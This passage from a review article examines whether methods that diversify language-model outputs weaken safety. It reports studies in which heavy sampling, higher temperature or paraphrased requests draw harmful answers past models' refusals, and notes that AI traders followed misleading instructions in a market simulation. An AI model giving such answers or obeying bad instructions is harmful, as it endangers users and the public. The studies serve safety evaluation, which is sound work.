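Zhang and colleagues tested whether VS weakens refusals, using 353 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures whether models comply with harmful requests. They ran the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B, and scored the answers with the benchmark's own judge. The table shows the average results.

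| Prompt | Refused | Not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 98.22% | 1.78% |
| Direct, with step-by-step reasoning | 98.58% | 1.42% |
| One answer at a time in a conversation | 98.60% | 1.40% |
| Plain list | 97.20% | 2.80% |
| VS-Standard | 97.45% | 2.55% |
| VS-CoT | 97.81% | 2.19% |
| VS-Multi | 97.91% | 2.09% |

The models refused more than 97% of the time with every prompt, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that VS doesn't compromise safety. The models also varied how they refused, so variety in the answers to a harmful request can be harmless. When asked about the quickest way to start a forest fire, one model gave a flat refusal, a warning that arson is illegal and dangerous, and an appeal to respect nature.

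The drop of 0.77 percentage points in the refusal rate for VS-Standard means that the number of answers that were not refusals rose by 43%. For the plain list, it rose by 57%. The differences in refusal rate are about the same size as the paper's stated margins of variation, so they could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it probably comes from asking for a list, since adding probabilities to the request didn't make it larger.

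The test is good evidence that VS doesn't cause widespread failures to refuse, but it could easily miss rare failures like those in the toy case. The safety appendix doesn't give the number of answers per prompt. If each prompt got one answer per model, six models and 353 prompts would produce 2,118 answers per method. A rise in the harmful rate from one in a million to one in a thousand on every prompt would then add about two harmful answers, while the measured gap between VS-Standard and direct requests would be about 16 answers.

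Two details make rare failures still harder to see. The paper's experiments used a temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens less likely than at 1.0. The safety results also don't include a version of VS with a low probability ceiling, which has the most explicit instruction to give unusual answers.

### How many clean answers are enough?

Suppose a tester samples $n$ answers and finds no harmful ones. If the true harmful rate is $p$ and the samples are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

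$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. So 300 clean answers show that the rate is probably below 1%, and 3,000 show that it is probably below 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean answers.

This bound applies to the average rate over the kinds of prompts in the test. A million harmless answers to cooking questions don't bound the rate of harmful answers to malware requests. Even among harmful requests, the average can be low while one prompt often gets a harmful answer.

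Telling whether a diversity method has raised the rate of harmful answers is harder than bounding that rate, because a tester needs enough harmful answers from both versions of the model to compare them. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need roughly 235,000 answers from each version.

### Harmful answers that small tests miss

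Angell and colleagues sampled far more answers than a normal safety test does. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without adding text to get around the models' safeguards. They first took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0. The table shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

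| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models look almost equally safe after one answer but differ greatly after 10,000. Alignment removed about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in the instruction-tuned Olmo model, which still gave a harmful answer to more than a sixth of the requests. Reducing diversity therefore doesn't reliably remove harmful answers.

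Errors by the judge could inflate these results. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers. But such errors can't easily explain the results for Llama-3.1-8B, because a judge that made them at that rate for every model would also have flagged far more than 17.9% of the requests for Olmo. The judge could still be less accurate on some models' answers than on others'.

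In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found that taking more samples, and more varied ones, exposes more unsafe answers to the same request. The experiment shows that rare harmful answers exist, but it doesn't compare ordinary models with models changed to be more diverse.

The wording of a request can matter even more than the number of samples. Angell and colleagues used another language model, Grok-3, to paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of each model and correcting for the difference. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

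Prompting methods also change the model's input, so a request for diverse perspectives, a random word or a list with probabilities could raise or lower the chance of harm by a large factor, even though the model's weights stay the same. The paraphrases didn't include any of these prompts, so the size and direction of their effect are uncertain.

### Refusals at different temperatures

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make answers more varied. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how temperature affects refusals. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, using five random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices) at each temperature. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

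Depending on the model, the 20 answers to a prompt did not all get the same label for 18% to 28% of prompts. Higher temperatures made refusals less consistent. Across the five seeds at a single temperature, the label changed for an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

They didn't make compliance more common on average. The share of answers with full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may be less coherent and so fail to address the request. Another possible explanation is that the model usually refuses some of the prompts and usually complies with others. Flattening the output distribution makes the less common response more likely, so it would increase compliance on the first group and reduce it on the second.

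Suppose a model complies with one of 100 harmful requests 90% of the time, and with each of the other 99 one time in a million. Doubling the whole-answer temperature reduces compliance to 75% on the first request and raises it to about one in a thousand on the others. Average compliance falls from 0.90% to 0.85%, even though 99 of the 100 requests are a thousand times as likely to get a harmful answer. A steady or improving average refusal rate, like those in the VS test, therefore doesn't rule out a large increase in rare harmful outputs.

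Many of the changes in Larsen's data, such as those between a refusal and a partial answer with warnings, were not changes from safe to harmful. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the share of prompts with a change across all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright was the least stable subject, with 89% of its 112 prompts unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models seem least consistent when it is least clear whether an answer would be harmful.

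The judge was also inconsistent. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 produced identical text with all five seeds for 154 prompts, yet the judge gave different labels to the identical answers for 9 of them. Judge errors therefore account for at least 9 of that model's 81 changes at temperature 0. They are unlikely to explain the whole increase with temperature, but they make the rates less certain.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the result from three samples matched the majority label from all 20 about 95% of the time. Three samples are useful for finding a model's usual response, but not rare ones. By the exact version of the formula above, three clean answers to a prompt only show that the rate of harmful answers to it is probably below 63%.

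### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

Developers can't sample billions of answers before releasing a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at Anthropic, estimates the risk at deployment from a much smaller test. It uses the probability that each request produces a harmful answer, not just whether one sampled answer was harmful. Requests with probabilities of 1% and one in a billion will both usually pass a single-answer test, but the first is far more likely to produce harm after release.

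The method starts by estimating this probability for every request in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest probability is an estimate of $Q(1000)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants. On a graph of $\log(-\log Q)$ against $\log n$, this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

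Suppose one request in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ probability of producing a harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ probability. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests would then be forecast to produce a harmful output about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the most dangerous request in a test of 1,000.

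Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests underestimated it in 72%.

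Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key terms. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

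The method forecasts the effect of more requests, not of a change to the model. But a developer could use it to compare a model before and after applying a diversity method. They would run the same requests through both versions, estimate the probabilities and fit a line to each version's estimates.

In the toy case, doubling the whole-answer temperature roughly halves the exponent of every small probability. Under the invented trend above, the worst request's exponent also halves when the number of requests grows about fiftyfold. By this arithmetic, the worst of 1,000 requests to the flattened model would be about as dangerous as the worst of 50,000 requests to the original. A real training method wouldn't change every request in the same way, so a developer would need to measure both versions.

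The forecasts assume that future requests resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the requests differ. Users who change their requests in response to refusals would break this assumption. The forecasts also cover at most 500,000 requests, far fewer than a popular assistant receives.

The choice of test depends on how much access someone has to the model. Angell and colleagues' estimates need the model's weights, and the faster calculations by Jones and colleagues need its token probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare events from prompts and answers alone, with as few as 200 evaluations. But they tested their method on answers that were too long or repetitive, not on harmful ones. The method also uses only the model's most likely answer to each prompt, so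 in its present form it couldn't detect harm that appears only when someone samples the same prompt many times.

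## When does varied output make a system safer?

Methods that restore variety can make rare harmful answers more common, but uniform behavior also has risks. A model that always gives the majority view hides disagreement, and thousands of copies that behave alike can all fail at once. Before a model is released, varied samples may also show testers more of what it can do. But these benefits depend on different kinds of variety, and random sampling provides only some of those kinds.

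### Contested questions

If 60% of raters prefer one side of a question, preference training can make a model take that side almost every time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, warn that repeated exposure to similar answers could make human thought more uniform, which they count as a long-term safety risk.

One study collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, and analyzed 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.0. In 79% of cases, the embeddings of a single model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

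Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human judgments on each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers, and people often disagreed. Scores from reward models and judge models matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or found the answers about equally good. A reward model can therefore favor one of two equally popular answers, and training then amplifies the difference. But part of the weaker match would occur with any imperfect judge, because correlations fall when answers differ little in quality.

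Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much sameness these similarity scores show. Two answers to one prompt share a topic, length and style, so they score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported 61% above 0.8 with a sampler meant to increase variety, so the effect is real but smaller than the raw scores suggest. These percentages may not be directly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues averaged similarity over each prompt's answers before counting, although their paper describes the results as pairs.

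The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, and 90% used a river while only 3% used weaving. The answers were therefore concentrated on one idea, not split into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", as they had first seemed to be. The river is a very old human metaphor for time, and nobody has measured how often people would choose it for the same request.

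More varied metaphors might not give a fairer account of public opinion. Even if a model's answers matched public opinion overall, each user would see only one of them. An answer that covers both sides informs every user, and Lake and colleagues found that aligned models often give such answers. Variety across answers matters more when each answer can express only one view, as when a researcher simulates people responding to a survey.

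### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy has a 1% chance of making a harmful choice on any given day. If the copies choose independently, about 10 fail each day. If they all make the same choice, all 1,000 fail on about 1 day in 100, and none fail on the other days. Both cases average 10 failures a day. The table also includes a case in which a trigger reaches every copy on 2% of days, and each copy then has a 50% chance of failing.

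| How the copies fail | Average failures per day | Days with no failures | Failures on the worst day in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | almost none | about 18 |
| All together | 10 | 99% | 1,000 |
| Shared trigger, then separate chances | 10 | 98% | about 500 |

Independent failures are safer if the company can repair 20 mistakes a day but not 500. Shared failures are safer if a single mistake can cause a disaster, such as publishing instructions for a weapon. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is 1% when the copies fail together, compared with more than 99.99% when they fail independently.

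Sampling variety doesn't make copies independent, because they share the same weights and may meet the same trigger, such as a misleading web page or an ambiguous instruction. In the last row of the table, each copy makes its own random choice, yet the failures still arrive together. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent samples that would vary as much as $n$ correlated ones:

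$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two copies' results. In the last row ρ is about 0.49, so the 1,000 copies are equivalent to about two independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make them equivalent to only 91.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this correlation in seven open models. Each model judged ten times, at temperature 0.7, whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between repeated judgments of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten judgments therefore held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and the researchers estimated that no number of further samples would be worth more than two. The models were judging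 correctness rather than making harmful choices, but the results show that ordinary sampling can produce outputs that are far from independent.

### Do different models fail differently?

Models with different weights still make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

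Random guessing is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer to each question. They scored shared failure for every pair among 38 models, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They then compared these scores with how much the models' answers differed on separate, open-ended requests.

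Shared failure was almost unrelated to how much two models' answers differed in meaning, averaging 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. It was more closely related to a measure that uses a compression program to detect sequences that two models' texts have in common, then adjusts for how often each character appears. By this measure, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. This is a correlation between existing models, so it doesn't show that making a model's texts less alike would prevent failures. But the results are a reason not to treat a higher embedding distance, the usual goal of diversity methods, as evidence of protection against shared mistakes.

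Shared errors can also make a vote among models less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

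Voting can still help when failures overlap less. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a program and ran each on a million test inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three versions failed 131 times. Voting therefore cut failures by about two-thirds, even though the versions shared some mistakes. If they had failed independently, the vote would have averaged less than one failure.

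When firms screen job applicants with language models that make similar judgments, the same people can be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. A qualified applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to get an interview elsewhere if the other models make the same mistake. Random ranking isn't a sensible goal, though, since some applicants may be unsuitable for the job.

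### Seeing more before release

Testers can fix only the failures they find, and varied output could help them find more. The best reason to think so is that ordinary tests are small compared with real use. The problem isn't limited to harmful text, since forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered power-seeking actions as well as requests for dangerous information. More direct support comes from Hajra and colleagues, who found that more varied samples exposed more unsafe answers.

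Varied output can help make a system safer when it is used in testing, even if the released model's output is no more varied. A tester could sample a model at a high temperature, or ask it for several possible actions, and find a harmful response that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. The developer could then train the model to avoid that response and release the model with its usual settings. The test would show that the harmful response was possible, but not how often users would have seen it. If the released model were more varied, testers might find more harmful answers simply because the model gave more of them.

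Repeated sampling also misses failures that depend on the situation. Suppose a model behaves the same way every time it meets a given situation, and fails in one situation out of 100. Testing it once in each of 300 randomly chosen situations gives a 95% chance of finding a failure, while testing it 300 times in one situation is no better than testing it once. If the model instead has a 1% chance of failing each time in every situation, 300 tests in one situation also give a 95% chance of finding a failure. Testers don't know which kind of failure a model has, so they need to vary the situations as well as take repeated samples.

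### When uniform behavior is safer

Refusals, factual statements and authorized actions should be consistent. If a company allows its assistant to issue refunds of up to $50, customers may benefit from varied explanations, but every copy of the assistant should keep to the limit. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues for consistency in safety more generally, because a refusal is not robust if a user can get around it by rewording the request, and regulated businesses need behavior they can reproduce and audit.

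The paper's framework distinguishes four aims. Factual accuracy and safety are better served by uniform answers, while usefulness to the user and fair representation are usually better served by variety. One request can involve several of these aims. For example, someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs consistent facts about drugs and consistent protection from dangerous doses, but also a range of treatments to consider.

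The aims can also conflict in training. Dhingra cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalize African American English, so making answers safer could also remove some groups' speech from them. In medicine, leaving out a patient's age or race may avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate. The framework identifies such conflicts but does not propose ways to resolve them.

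A model can be consistent and still be wrong, for example by always giving the same incorrect dose. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) shows how the value of agreement depends on whether the shared information is right. The researchers simulated a stock market and gradually replaced random traders with copies of a language model. When the AI traders had an accurate signal of the stock's value, adding more of them kept the price closer to that value. The researchers then gave every AI trader comments claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

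The comments also told the traders to act on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience to bad instructions. Each market contained only one language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues accounted for the models' response to the price gap and estimated that averaging trades across any number of models could remove at most about half of the remaining variance. More capable models had more strongly correlated behavior, so a mixture of the best models might offer less protection than the number of models suggests.

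### Matching variety to the task

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight kinds and argues that developers should decide what may vary before trying to increase variety. Its strongest reason is that a general request for different answers can make a model invent false ones when only one answer is right.

| Kind of request | Example | What should vary |
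|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
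| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone or other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

Their method first asks the model to classify the request, then adds instructions for that type of request. For a mathematics problem, it tells the model that there is one correct answer and asks for different ways to reach it. For a story, it asks the model to vary elements such as genre, theme and point of view.

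Jain and colleagues tested the new method on 344 prompts with five models, taking five answers per prompt. On questions with one correct answer, general requests for variety produced about two different answers on average, while the new method produced one with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. On mathematics problems, the new method produced two or three different ways to reach the solution, which general requests for variety did not. It also increased variety in open-ended tasks.

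The extra variety seemed to lower quality when a general reward model scored the responses. The loss was very small when judge models used a separate checklist for each prompt, though their five-point scale might miss small losses. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also used task-specific judges in DARLING's reward. This increased useful variety further and let training discourage variety on questions with one right answer, so the approach isn't limited to prompting.

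The method depends on the model classifying the request correctly. The commercial models did so about 85% of the time, and the two smaller open models about half the time. If a model mistakes a factual question for creative writing, the added instructions could encourage it to invent facts.

The eight kinds of request also don't include harmful requests or actions by agents, so the experiments don't show that the method keeps refusals consistent. For example, if someone asks for a story in which a chemist explains how to make a poison, the request is creative writing, so the method would encourage variety in plot and tone. But every version of the story should leave out a working recipe, which requires a separate safety rule that applies to all kinds of request.
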